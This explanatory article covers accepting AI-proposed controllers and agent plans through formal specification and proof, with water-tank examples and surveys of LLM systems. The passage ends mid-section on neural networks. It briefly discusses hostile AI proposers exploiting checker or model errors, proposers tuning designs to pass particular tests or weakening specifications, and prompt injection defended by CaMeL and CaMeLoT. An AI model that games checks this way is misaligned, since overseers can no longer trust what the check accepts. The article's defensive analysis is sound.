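# Accepting AI-designed controllers by formal specification instead of inspection

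## What does it mean to accept a controller on its specification?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system behaves as a written specification requires. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers use it to find bugs and security holes. In most of that work, a person designed the system and could read all of it, given enough time. AI systems now produce designs that nobody can read in full, such as a neural network with millions of weights that steers a vehicle, or thousands of lines of generated code that run a pumping station. One response is to write down in a formal language what the design must do, and to install it only if a checking program confirms a proof that it does. Engineers then don't need to know where the design came from or how it works inside to accept that it meets the written requirements.

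In control engineering, a controller is a program or neural network that reads measurements of a physical system and chooses that system's next input. Engineers call the physical system the plant, whether it is a chemical works, an aircraft or a domestic boiler. Once the two are connected, the controller's output changes the plant, which changes the next measurement, which changes the controller's next output. The pair running together is called the closed loop, and nearly everything worth proving about a controller is a fact about the closed loop.

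A plan is a sequence of actions or a trajectory worked out in advance. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, define the plan of an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) as a finite sequence of actions, each paired with the state just before it. A typical requirement on such a plan is that actions occur in a certain order, such as authentication before any access to data. A controller, by contrast, responds to each measurement as it arrives and may run for years, with no predetermined last step.

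A water tank illustrates how this works. The tank holds between 0 and 10 whole units and starts at 5. At each step, the pump adds 2 units if it is on, and customers draw either 0 or 1. An AI system, the proposer, has supplied a controller that turns the pump on when the level is 4 or less and leaves it off otherwise. The owner has two requirements. The level requirement is that the level always stays between 1 and 9. The refill requirement is that whenever the level is 4 or less, it eventually returns to 5 or more.

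### Why reading and testing fall short

Anyone can read the tank's controller, because it is a single line that mentions the pump. A neural network that did the same job would be a table of numbers, none of which refers specifically to the pump. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, remark that a deep network with thousands of parameters is hard to model even after its makers stop training it, and current networks are far larger. Long machine-written code is a little easier to inspect, since each line means something. But a reviewer who understands every line can still miss what the lines do together after three weeks of running.

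Testing is attractive because it requires no understanding of the design, but it can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible cases. Each test of the tank follows one sequence of customer draws, and there are 2^1000 possible sequences over 1,000 steps. Testers therefore assume that untested cases resemble tested ones. This is often reasonable for hand-built machinery but doubtful for neural networks. Seshia and colleagues cite work in which input changes too small for a person to notice alter a learned classifier's answer. In code, a single branch that depends on a date or a counter can also make untested cases behave differently. So although a failed test is conclusive, a passed one is evidence only about that run and possibly similar ones.

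### The claim, and who has to be trusted

Seshia and colleagues list three inputs to verification: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. For a controller, the claim is that if the environment behaves as assumed, every possible behaviour of the plant model under that controller satisfies the specification. In symbols, this is M ∥ C ⊨ φ, where M is the model of the plant, C is the controller, φ is the specification, ∥ means "running together with" and ⊨ means "satisfies".

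*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the standard way to state exactly what it means for every execution of a program to satisfy a property. An execution is an infinite sequence of states, a property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if every sequence it can produce is in the set. This definition does not depend on the program's author, its style or the method that produced it.

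The classic account of how to accept code without trusting its author comes from operating systems. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes a computer that receives machine code from a stranger and whose owner wants to run it at full speed. The owner, or consumer, publishes a safety policy that states which operations the code may perform and under what conditions, what will be true when the code starts, and what must be true when it stops. The stranger, or producer, supplies the code with a proof that it obeys the policy. The consumer's machine computes from the code a logical formula, the verification condition, whose truth guarantees compliance, and then checks that the supplied proof proves that formula. After this, the code can run any number of times with no further checks.

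Computing the formula afresh ties the proof to the code. If someone alters an instruction, the formula normally changes and the old proof no longer fits. Necula concludes that if the proof does still fit, the altered code also obeys the policy. He contrasts this with cryptographic signatures, which establish who wrote the code but require the consumer to trust that the author made no mistake.

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) gives the example of an operating-system kernel with a table of entries, each made of a tag and a data word. Under the safety policy, a user's code may read its own entry, may write that entry's data word only if the tag is not zero, and may not touch anything else in the table. The paper's main experiment used packet filters, which are small programs that pick out the network traffic an application wants. The filters were written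 in hand-tuned assembly language, which is very hard to read. The kernel checked each filter's proof of memory safety once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and nobody at the receiving end read the code. Necula later reported that the filters ran ten times faster than equivalents in a standard interpreted filter language, the conventional safe option.

The scheme depends on checking a proof being much easier than finding one. Necula reports that a naive implementation of the rules his checker relies on takes a couple of pages of code. To produce a proof, however, the producer has to supply loop invariants (statements that stay true each time round a loop), which Necula names as the main difficulty in certification. He doubted that direct verification would scale to programs of realistic size and hoped that compilers would generate proofs as they compiled. The producer does all of this work and can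 do it offline with any tool. An AI proposer can therefore do it without changing the consumer's task.

What the consumer still has to trust is the trusted base, meaning everything that must be right for a verification result to mean what people take it to mean. For the tank it has four parts. The specification has to express what the owner wants. The model of the plant has to be accurate, and that includes the environment assumption that customers never draw more than 1 unit per step. The checker has to be sound. And the controller that runs the pump has to be the one that went through the check, on hardware that executes it faithfully and with a gauge that reads correctly. (The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal of 2024 is built on a similar division, into a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.)

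Even in Necula and Lee's small case, the model was a simplification. Their abstract machine describes the DEC Alpha processor but leaves out the pipeline, the cache, timing and interrupts. They defend these omissions by arguing that a complete description would be extremely complex and probably difficult to trust. That seems right, but leaving out timing means that their guarantee does not cover it.

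The trusted base does not include the proposer, because no valid proof exists for a controller that violates the specification, and the checker rejects it whether the proposer is incompetent or hostile. An incompetent proposer will therefore have most of its controllers rejected. A hostile proposer can still supply a controller that meets the specification but is objectionable in some respect the specification does not cover. It can also exploit an error in the model or the checker, and a powerful search over designs is good at finding whatever passes. The argument fails if the proposer also writes the specification, the model or the checker, because it is then part of the trusted base.

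### How to write "always" and "eventually"

The owner's two requirements are in English, and a checker needs them in a language with exact meanings. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed temporal logic for this. He described a system by its set of states, its starting states, and a relation linking each state to its possible successors. This description fits any system that moves in discrete steps, including the tank and, according to Pnueli, even biological systems and programs that drive robots.

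Linear temporal logic, or LTL, takes ordinary true-or-false facts about a state, such as "the level is at least 1", joins them with "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and adds operators for time:

| Operator | Reading | True at step t when |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next p | p holds at step t + 1 |
| F p | eventually p | p holds at step t or at some later step |
| G p | always p | p holds at step t and at every later step |
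| p U q | p until q | q holds at step t or some later step, and p holds at every step from t until then |

The level requirement is G (1 ≤ x ≤ 9), where x is the level. The refill requirement is G (x ≤ 4 → F x ≥ 5). Because the F is inside the G, the obligation to refill applies anew at every step where x ≤ 4.

The AI's controller would fail a slightly different specification, in which the owner asked for the level to reach exactly 5. The pump can raise the level from 4 directly to 6, and if the customers then stop drawing from the tank, the level stays at 6 forever.

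Pnueli treated these two patterns, which he called invariance and eventuality, as the main ones in program correctness. His standard example of eventuality is an operating system that must sooner or later grant each request. Today the usual terms are safety, for properties on which something bad never happens, and liveness, for properties on which something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider made both exact:

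- P is a safety property if every execution that violates P has a finite beginning after which no continuation could satisfy P. The damage happens at an identifiable point and is beyond repair.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning whatsoever has some continuation that satisfies P. However badly things have gone so far, the good thing may still come.

The level requirement is a safety property because once the tank reads 0, nothing later can undo the violation. The refill requirement is a liveness property, since a tank that has sat at 3 for a year might still refill tomorrow. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property that can be expressed as a set of executions is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

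Liveness requirements are needed because a controller can meet every safety requirement and still do too little. The newsletter Computer Things gives the usual argument, that a system which does nothing satisfies every safety property. This is true of a database but not quite true of a plant. If the pump never runs, customers empty the tank and the level requirement fails. But a controller that turns the pump on only when the level is down to 1 does meet the level requirement, because the tank never drops below 1 or rises above its starting level. With steady demand, the level sinks to 1 and then stays between 1 and 3 indefinitely, and only the refill requirement rules this out.

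### Deadlines, real numbers and a score

"Eventually" is a weak requirement for an engineer, because a refill after a century would satisfy it. Pnueli saw that it doesn't distinguish a response within 10 milliseconds from one within 10 seconds, but set the problem aside. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL), which can express such time limits. STL differs from LTL in that its basic facts are inequalities over real-valued signals, such as a speed or a temperature, and its temporal operators carry time intervals. G[a,b] p means that p holds throughout the period from a to b time units from now, and F[a,b] p means that p holds at some moment in that period.

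*Enhancing Transformation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic Using LLMs* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a standard test problem for car transmissions: G[0,27] (speed > 50 → F[1,3] (rpm < 3000)). Whenever the speed exceeds 50 during the first 27 time units, the engine must be below 3,000 revolutions per minute at some point between 1 and 3 time units later.

With a deadline of one step, the tank's refill requirement is G (x ≤ 4 → F[0,1] x ≥ 5). The deadline makes this a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, because missing it is an identifiable event that no later behavior can repair.

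Nested intervals are easy to get wrong. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (Melani, Bartocci and Chiari, 2025) discusses two requirements on an angle a in a railway system, G[3,50] (F[5,20] a ≥ 80) and G[10,60] (a ≥ 80 → G[20,40] a < 60). Each looks reasonable, but no signal can satisfy both. The first requires the angle to reach 80 at least once in any 16 consecutive steps between step 8 and step 70, so it must reach 80 at some step s between 10 and 25. The second then requires it to stay below 60 from step s + 20 to step s + 40, which is 21 consecutive steps without reaching 80. Melani and colleagues note that an engineer would hardly see this at a glance. When controllers are accepted by proof, such a contradiction is at least a safe mistake, because no controller could pass.

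Their version of STL uses whole time steps, as the tank does, and allows only bounded intervals. They argue that neither restriction matters much in practice, because digital hardware also runs in steps and a finite horizon is acceptable if it is long enough for the real situation, such as an aircraft's flight.

Because STL uses numbers, it can also express by how much a signal meets a requirement. Fainekos and Pappas proposed such a measure in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. In 2010, Donzé and Maler restated it for STL in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* and gave the rules most people now use. The score of an inequality f ≥ 0 is the value of f. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest score over its interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.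 A positive score means the signal satisfies the formula, and a negative score means it does not.

Suppose customers draw 1 unit at every step, so that the tank runs through the levels 5, 4, 5, 4. The level requirement requires both x − 1 ≥ 0 and 9 − x ≥ 0. Each inequality's score is the value of its left side, and the requirement takes the smaller of the two scores. At level 5 both scores are 4, and at level 4 they are 3 and 5, so the requirement scores 4 and 3 respectively. "Always" then takes the smallest value along the trace, which gives a robustness of 3. Donzé and Maler restate a theorem that any other trace whose scores differ from these by less than 3 at every step gets the same verdict. The tank would therefore still have been within bounds if the gauge had misread the level by 2.9 units throughout.

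The refill requirement, with its one-step deadline, gets a very different score on the same trace. At the second reading the level is 4, and the highest it reaches within the deadline is 5, exactly what the formula requires, so the margin is 0. That hardly matters if the level is always a whole number, but in a real tank it might come back only to 4.98, which would violate the requirement.

Donzé and Maler point out that the score can miss differences in timing. Four signals can reach the same peak, three of them inside the permitted interval and one just after it. The three get identical scores, even though one of them nearly missed the deadline and hardly differs from the signal that failed. Donzé and Maler therefore define a separate measure of robustness in time. A more basic limit is that robustness, as defined here, describes a single trace, so learning about all the traces requires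 some way to search them.

### Searching every behaviour

Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis in France, independently developed such a search, called model checking, in 1981. Their *Model Checking* describes it as an algorithm that determines whether a model satisfies a temporal-logic formula and, if it does not, returns a counterexample, an actual execution that shows what went wrong.

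For the level requirement, the search is simple enough to do by hand. It starts from level 5 and lists every level that can follow, then every level that can follow those, until no new levels appear.

| Level | Pump | Next level if customers draw 0 | Next level if they draw 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | off | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | on | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | off | 6 | 5 |

The list stops growing at three levels, so the closed loop can only be at 4, 5 or 6. These all lie between 1 and 9, which means the level requirement holds for every sequence of draws, however long. The search doesn't have to try each of the 2^1000 sequences, which are too many to test, because it works through states, and any two histories that reach the same state have the same possible futures.

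The set {4, 5, 6} is also a good certificate, which is evidence that a proposer could send with its design. A checker only has to confirm that the set contains the starting level, that none of the six moves in the table leads out of the set, and that the set lies within the bounds. This is proof by induction, which Pnueli gives as the general method for invariance, and it does not depend on how the proposer found the set.

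Refilling needs a different argument, because no single state can violate a liveness property. The proof uses the distance from the current level to 5. While the level is 4 or less, the pump adds 2 per step and customers take at most 1, so this distance shrinks by at least 1 per step and the level must eventually reach 5. The only low level that ever occurs is 4, and from there one step is enough, so the version with the deadline also holds.

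A model checker establishes the same result mechanically by searching for a violation. Vardi's *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic* explains that programs and specifications both describe sets of computations, so both can be translated into automata and compared. *LTL Model Checking* (Tripakis, 2019) describes the procedure. The checker negates the formula, builds an automaton that accepts exactly the infinite sequences satisfying the negation, and combines it with the system so that the two move in step. If the combination has no accepted run, no behaviour of the system violates the formula.

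The automata are usually Büchi automata, finite machines that read an infinite sequence and accept it if they pass through a marked state infinitely often. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) notes that mechanical procedures can turn any temporal formula into such an automaton.

The negation of the refill requirement is that, from some step onwards, the level is always 4 or less. This can be expressed as an automaton with two states, "waiting" and "stuck", of which "stuck" is marked. In "waiting", the automaton can read any level and stay there. If the level is 4 or less, it can also move to "stuck", where it can remain only while the level is 4 or less. In the combined search, the automaton can enter "stuck" when the tank is at 4, but the next level is 5 or 6. "Stuck" has no move for either, so that run ends. No infinite run stays in "stuck", so the tank has no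 behaviour that violates the requirement.

### A fault that testing misses

The same controller could contain a hidden rule that counts completed steps and switches the pump off permanently when the count reaches 1,000. Until then, it would behave exactly as it did without the rule. The rule could be there by accident, since counters that run out are a long-standing kind of software bug.

The faulty controller passes every test of 1,000 steps, whatever the customers do. If a step is one minute, each test covers more than sixteen hours. The robustness scores don't reveal the fault either, because the level stays at 4, 5 or 6 throughout and so no such test scores below 3 on the level requirement. Even a proof can miss the fault if the specification's horizon is too short, since the bounded formula G[0,1000] (1 ≤ x ≤ 9) is true of the faulty controller. Melani and colleagues' proviso that the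 horizon must be long enough matters a lot in a case like this.

The model checker has to include the controller's memory in the state, so a state is now a level together with a count. With 11 levels and 1,001 values of the count (0 to 1,000, where the count stops), there are at most 11,011 states, of which only 3,004 are reachable. A search outwards from the start finds the earliest violation of the level requirement at step 1,004. In one such run, the customers draw nothing at the first step and 1 unit at every step after that. The level then alternates and is at 4 when the count reaches 1,000. The pump stops, and the level falls to 3, 2, 1 and then 0.

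The refill requirement also fails, and it can fail even when the level stays within its bounds. Suppose the level is 4 when the pump stops and the customers draw nothing from then on. The tank stays at 4 forever, between 1 and 9 but never refilled. No finite test could have exposed this failure, because a refill might still come later. Tripakis (2019) writes in *Formal Specification* that a violated safety property has a finite error trace, whereas a violated liveness property has an infinite one. The model checker can still report the infinite run finitely, as a path to the state with level 4 and count 1,000 followed by a loop from that state to itself. The two-state automaton at most doubles the number of states to search, to 22,022.

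All this depends on the checker having the controller's actual program. If someone gave it the proposer's summary instead, "pump on at 4 or less", the proof would be valid but would apply to a different controller.

The tank example also shows how quickly the search can grow. Adding one counter that runs to 1,000 raised the bound on the number of states from 11 to 11,011. A 32-bit counter, which is common in software, would raise it to about 47 billion. A neural network that reads real-valued measurements does not have a finite list of states to search, so verifying one requires methods other than a plain search.

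## How do AI systems propose controllers and plans that a checker can accept?

The tank's owner could manage without an AI proposer, because synthesis computes a controller directly from a specification, which makes the result correct by construction. Synthesis treats control as a game in which the controller sets the pump, the customers choose how much to draw, and the controller must satisfy the specification whatever they do.

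For the level requirement, a synthesis program starts with the permitted levels, 1 to 9, and deletes any level from which neither pump setting guarantees a permitted next level. It repeats this until there are no more levels to delete. In this example, it deletes none. The pump must run at level 1, or a draw would empty the tank, and it must stay off at levels 8 and 9, or the level could pass 9. Both settings are safe at levels 2 to 7. The refill requirement narrows the choice, and turning the pump on at every level up to 4 meets it.

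### What synthesis costs

For LTL in general, synthesis takes far more computation than this. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner gave an algorithm in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (1989) whose running time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and later work showed that no algorithm can avoid doubly exponential time in the worst case. Checking a given controller takes time proportional to the size of the closed-loop model multiplied by a single exponential in the length of the formula. For a formula of length 10, ignoring constants, the single exponential is 2^10, or 1,024, while the double exponential is 2^(2^10), a number with 309 digits.

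The extra exponential arises because a controller must act before later inputs arrive. The automaton for a formula can be exponentially larger than the formula, and it may allow several next states for the same input, as the two-state automaton for the refill requirement left open when to enter "stuck". A model checker can handle these choices because it searches all of them. A controller must produce an output at each step, so synthesis needs an automaton with only one next state for each state and input, and removing the choices can make the automaton exponentially larger again.

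GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, is a restricted form of LTL that needs much less computation for synthesis. Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar introduced its synthesis algorithm in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (2006). A GR(1) specification contains starting conditions, rules about single steps, and a requirement that certain goals be reached infinitely often if certain things happen infinitely often in the environment. The tank fits this form. Its bounds are a rule about single steps, and its refill requirement is equivalent to G F (x ≥ 5), which means the level is at least 5 infinitely often. The algorithm takes time on the order of N^3, where N is the number of states. That is manageable for small N, but N doubles with every on-off signal, so 40 signals give about a trillion states.

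An AI proposer is useful when a reasonably small correct controller exists but synthesis would take too long to compute it. It can't always avoid the worst case, because for some formulas even the smallest correct controller is doubly exponential in size. A plant may also need code in a particular industrial language that fits an existing project, and a language model can write this directly. However, synthesis can establish that no controller meets the specification, while an AI proposer given two contradictory requirements just keeps failing.

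### Propose, check and repair

The proposer starts with the requirements, a description of the plant, and a list of the measurements the controller may read and the outputs it may set. It returns a candidate. A compiler usually checks the candidate first, because rejecting malformed code takes little compute. Another program then translates the candidate into the checker's input language. The candidate is accepted only if the checker returns a proof. Otherwise the checker returns a counterexample, or no verdict if it runs out of time or meets a construct it can't handle.

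A raw counterexample is a list of variable values at each step, which is hard to act on. So a program maps it back to the source code and adds it to the next prompt, along with the failed candidate and the requirement that candidate broke. For the faulty tank controller, which switched the pump off permanently after 1,000 steps, the mapped counterexample would show that the level reached 0 at step 1,004 and that the pump had been off since the counter reached its limit. A poor fix would raise the limit to 10,000. Every test of 1,004 steps would then pass, but the model checker would find the same failure at step 10,004. The loop ends when the checker confirms a proof or the allowed attempts run out.

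A sound checker accepts only controllers that meet the specification, no matter how many attempts are made and even if the proposer uses feedback from every earlier rejection. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the loop needs 1/p attempts on average, so a weak proposer slows the search without making the accepted controller less safe.

Unlike a sound proof checker, a test suite becomes more likely to let a faulty controller through as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a test suite wrongly passes 1% of faulty controllers. After 100 independent faulty submissions, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A proposer that learns from its failures could raise that chance further by adjusting its designs to those particular tests. A bug in a proof checker would create the same problem. The specification also has to stay fixed between attempts,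 or the proposer could pass by weakening it.

### Which systems use proofs

Recent systems share this loop but use very different checkers. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) generates Java controllers for robots. *Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) and *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generate code for programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that run pumps, valves and conveyor belts. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) turns written plant descriptions into control diagrams, and *AI Control Scientist* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) designs and tunes feedback controllers.

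| System | Proofs in the loop | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Three proof tools, applied to a model extracted from the Java | Compiler, coding rules, coverage of requirements |
| Liu and colleagues | Model checking | Compiler |
| Tu and colleagues | None | Checklist review by the language model, compiler, tests of the running program |
| Koziolek and colleagues | None | A further language-model call, then human review |
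| Wang and colleagues | None | Syntax and control-theory rules, simulation |

Wei and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that feedback from proofs helps. They had Claude Opus 4.8 write Java controllers for a ground robot, an underwater vehicle's safety system and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. The finished programs were 221 to 618 lines long. Their pipeline, FORGE, extracts a state machine from the Java, which works only because the prompts confine the model to a narrow subset of the language. Dafny then tries to prove that each transition meets its stated conditions, FDR4 searches for deadlocks and endless internal loops, and the theorem prover Isabelle checks invariants and whether every state has an available operation. When FDR4 finds a deadlock, for example, the pipeline identifies the Java block responsible and prompts the model to add a transition out of the deadlock.

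All 15 runs of the loop passed all three tools within two or three iterations, whereas none of 30 single-pass generations did. Twenty of the single-pass failures reveal little about how the controllers would behave, because all ten programs for the chemical detector failed to compile and all ten for the ground robot contained a name that clashed with a reserved word. A better comparison is the experiment in which the model received compiler and extraction errors but no proof results. Each run continued until the code compiled and converted cleanly, but at least one proof tool still rejected the result in all 15 runs.

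The proofs cover less than the 15 successes might suggest. FORGE generates Dafny's conditions from the Java code, so they can reveal that one transition blocks another, but they would probably miss a distance threshold copied wrongly from the requirements. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not proved that the extracted model is faithful to the Java code. The loop also sometimes repairs things that did not need repair. For example, Isabelle rejected the chemical detector's final mode because no operation was available there, although stopping in that mode was harmless. The repair added a step that does nothing.

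Results are weaker for industrial code. In Agents4PLC, a compiler and then a model checker examine each program, a debugging agent repairs failures, and the system switches to a different plan after a set number of attempts. Tu and colleagues retested it with seven language models on 117 tasks, using a separate model checker and properties hidden from the generating systems. On average, 63.9% of Agents4PLC's programs passed, compared with 72.6% for their own system, SemaPLC. With the strongest model, GPT-5.5, the figures were 78.6% and 82.1%.

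A program passes this benchmark if it satisfies at least 80% of its properties. A tank controller with five requirements could therefore violate the level requirement and still pass by meeting the other four. The benchmark can also fail a correct program, because it counts an undecided property as a failure. In a separate pool of SemaPLC programs, the model checker reached no verdict on any of the 174 properties of programs with timers. This is a serious gap because timers are very common in industrial control.

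SemaPLC outscored Agents4PLC without using proofs in its loop. It relies on tests of the running program, and after any edit, earlier passes no longer count. In one refinery task, the flow setpoint had to be 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when the sensor failed, with the sensor failure taking priority. When a test forced low flow, the setpoint was 2,500, so the system repaired the code that chose between the two values. On the benchmark of separate programs, SemaPLC took about 71 seconds per task, against 454 for Agents4PLC, largely because Agents4PLC called the model checker repeatedly. The systems differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that tests give better feedback than proofs. But it does suggest using quick tests to guide repairs and a proof to decide acceptance.

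Without a proof, human reviewers do much of the work. Koziolek and colleagues, at the engineering company ABB, used GPT-5 to produce diagrams for 65 plant sections and compared them with expert-reviewed versions. The model got 98.6% of the main control connections right, and 168 of 173 alarm settings. The comparison left out the additional logic between blocks, because engineers can write it correctly in many ways. That logic includes many of the interlocks that stop one device when another is in a dangerous state, so the score omits much of what a safety proof would have to cover.

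Koziolek and colleagues estimate that the system saves 94 to 96% of the labour, but this excludes checking that the diagrams are correct, which takes a median of about 43 minutes per section. Engineers have to do this check whether or not they use the system. Including it in the labour both with and without the system reduces the saving to between 63 and 72%. Acceptance by proof could replace this checking, which then accounts for about nine-tenths of the remaining labour.

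AI Control Scientist uses simulation as its final check. One language-model agent converts a request such as "avoid overshoot" into a plant model and numerical limits. A second writes the controller, and a tool checks its syntax and conditions from control theory, such as whether the inputs can influence every part of the plant's state. A third agent chooses a scoring function and a range of settings, and a conventional optimiser searches that range by running simulations. In tests on six classes of plant with 50 cases each, the pass rate was 98–100% for four classes, 90% for unstable second-order systems and 74% for higher-order ones. ControlAgent, an earlier language-model system, had pass rates of 74% and 54% on those last two classes.

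Wang and colleagues call the code "verified" once it passes the second agent's checks, but neither those checks nor the simulations prove that the controller meets its limits under all conditions. For some of these plants, a partial proof would take very little work, because a linear system without delay is stable exactly when all its closed-loop poles (numbers an engineer can compute from the equations) have negative real parts. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, find a similar lack of stability proofs where language models adjust controllers during operation, and call it the field's central open problem.

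### Checking plans before anyone carries them out

A plan can be much easier to check than a controller. If each action has a known effect, the checker can step through the plan once, confirming that every action is possible when its turn comes and that the last one reaches the goal. Finding a plan, however, may require searching an enormous number of sequences. Because checking can be easier than finding, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that a language model should suggest plans while external validators accept or reject them and return the errors. In Blocks World, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks, GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems alone and 82% with up to 15 rounds of feedback from a validator. When the researchers disguised the puzzle with unrelated words, GPT-4 solved only 10% even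 with feedback.

The claim in that title soon became dated. Later in 2024, Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati reported that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of Blocks World problems without a validator, and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The argument for validation still holds when models plan well, because even at 97.8% about one plan in 45 is wrong, and nothing in the plan itself shows that it is.

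Verifier feedback can also improve the proposer permanently. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023), Yunhao Yang and colleagues had a language model write several small controllers for each driving task and used a model checker to count how many specifications each one satisfied. They then trained the model to prefer the controllers that satisfied more. The share of specifications satisfied rose from 60% to 90%. This training reduces the number of attempts the loop needs, but each controller from the trained model still needs its own proof. It also rewards the model for whatever the checker accepts, including unwanted behaviour that the specification doesn't forbid.

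AI agents' plans are harder to check than a block-stacking sequence because they branch, loop and depend on data that arrives later. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks such plans before the agent calls any tool. It extends CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defense against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in an email or web page hijack the agent. In CaMeL, one language model writes the plan as restricted Python code and never sees untrusted text. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't use tools.

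CaMeLoT translates the Python into a finite-state machine and records which values came from untrusted sources. The model checker nuXmv then checks this machine against rules in computation tree logic (CTL), a temporal logic that can distinguish what happens on all possible paths from what happens on some path. One example plan reads a channel's messages, has the second model extract Bob's email address, and sends Bob a message. This breaks the rule that on every path, whenever the agent sends a direct message, the recipient's address must come from a trusted source. The counterexample traces the address from the messages to the send command, and CaMeLoT uses this trace to prompt the first model to repair the plan.

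Nikolaou and colleagues also tested rules about a whole plan, such as a requirement that the agent eventually resolve or escalate every security ticket it opens. They wrote seven unsafe variants of a plan for handling a security alert. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL, which examines one tool call at a time, caught one. This shows that temporal rules can express things that single-call rules miss, though the researchers designed the variants to make that point. On 97 ordinary tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, both systems allowed 42 plans that worked as intended, blocked 17, and allowed 22 that failed to do what the user had asked. The researchers had turned repair off for this comparison, except to replace unsupported code, so the results don't show how often counterexamples lead to a good plan.

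The translation to a state machine deliberately ignores the conditions on branches and loops and treats every route through the plan as possible. If a rule about all routes holds in this larger set, it also holds in the real plan, provided the translation is otherwise correct. However, CaMeLoT can reject a safe plan because of a route that could never occur. It can also wrongly pass a rule that requires only that some route exist. For example, the checker might confirm that an agent can still change a password after finding a suspicious transaction, based on a route that the real conditions rule out.

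Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of agents' plans and found no method that was at once sound, complete (able to accept every safe plan), scalable, faithful to the meaning of the task and able to preserve the agent's usefulness. CaMeLoT cannot accept every safe plan, and its proofs do not cover what happens inside each tool. One of its rules is described as "Human approval before strong action", but the formula requires only that the agent has called the tool that requests approval. The example of a safe plan requests approval and then isolates a computer from the network without checking the reply. Whether a person must agree first therefore depends on how the approval tool behaves.

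## Can verification cope with neural networks and full-sized systems?

A system with n on-off variables has 2^n possible states. A controller that stores ten 32-bit numbers has 320 such variables, and 300 are enough to give about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Researchers call this growth "state explosion". The search used for the water tank listed reachable states one at a time, and state explosion rules that out for almost any full-sized system.

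### Proofs that don't list the states

Symbolic model checking uses formulas to represent sets of states. The formula 1 ≤ x ≤ 9 describes nine tank levels, or 9 × 2^32 states if the controller also has a 32-bit counter that the formula doesn't mention, and the checker computes the successors of the whole set in one operation. Jerry Burch, Edmund Clarke and colleagues described the method in *Symbolic Model Checking: 10^20 States and Beyond* (1990). They stored the formulas as decision diagrams, graphs that keep only one copy of any repeated part. This works when the set of states has a regular structure, but the diagrams grow exponentially for circuits that multiply two numbers.

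Bounded model checking, which Armin Biere and colleagues proposed in 1999, checks only whether a violation can occur within k steps. The checker makes a copy of the variables for each step, writes the problem as one large true-or-false formula and passes it to a general-purpose solver. It is very good at finding bugs, but a clean result covers only k steps. On the faulty tank controller, a check with a bound of 1,000 would miss the empty tank that a bound of 1,004 would reveal.

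The same solver can sometimes prove that a requirement holds for all time, using the same induction as the tank's certificate. With a single query, it checks whether any level between 1 and 9 can lead to a level outside that range, and for the original controller it finds none that can.

Abstraction removes detail from the model. Suppose a controller would stop the pump permanently if a 32-bit counter ever reached 5 billion. Without the counter, the model has only 11 states, but it must allow the pump to stop at any moment, so the checker finds a run in which the tank empties. Replaying that run on the full controller shows that it can't happen, because a 32-bit counter returns to zero at about 4.3 billion. The checker then adds this fact to the small model and tries again. Clarke and colleagues automated this loop in 2000.

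Engineers can also split a system into parts and check each one separately. Ten tanks on a shared water main have 11^10 combinations of levels, or about 26 billion, but checking each tank separately covers only 110 levels in total. Each tank's proof assumes that the main can deliver 2 units whenever the pump runs, and a separate proof about the main must guarantee this. The main's proof may in turn assume that no tank draws more than 2 units. This mutual dependence is sound if each guarantee at a given step relies on the other only at earlier steps.

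None of these methods removes the worst case, and ordinary industrial code, such as programs with timers, can still be too hard for them. But an untrusted proposer can supply much of what they need, such as a useful invariant or the assumptions each part makes about the others, because the checker confirms each one. AI-written proofs of large programs work the same way, with the AI proposing the proof and a checker confirming it.

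### Bounding a neural network's output

Most verified neural controllers use ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The verifier must show that the network's output stays within bounds for all of the infinitely many inputs in some range.

For example, a network with two neurons could control a relief valve. Its input x, between −2 and 2, is the amount by which the pressure exceeds its target. The neurons compute a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 1), and the network sends the valve the command y = a − b. The valve therefore stays shut when x is negative, opens in proportion to x between 0 and 1, and is fully open when x is above 1. The requirement is that y never exceeds 1.2.

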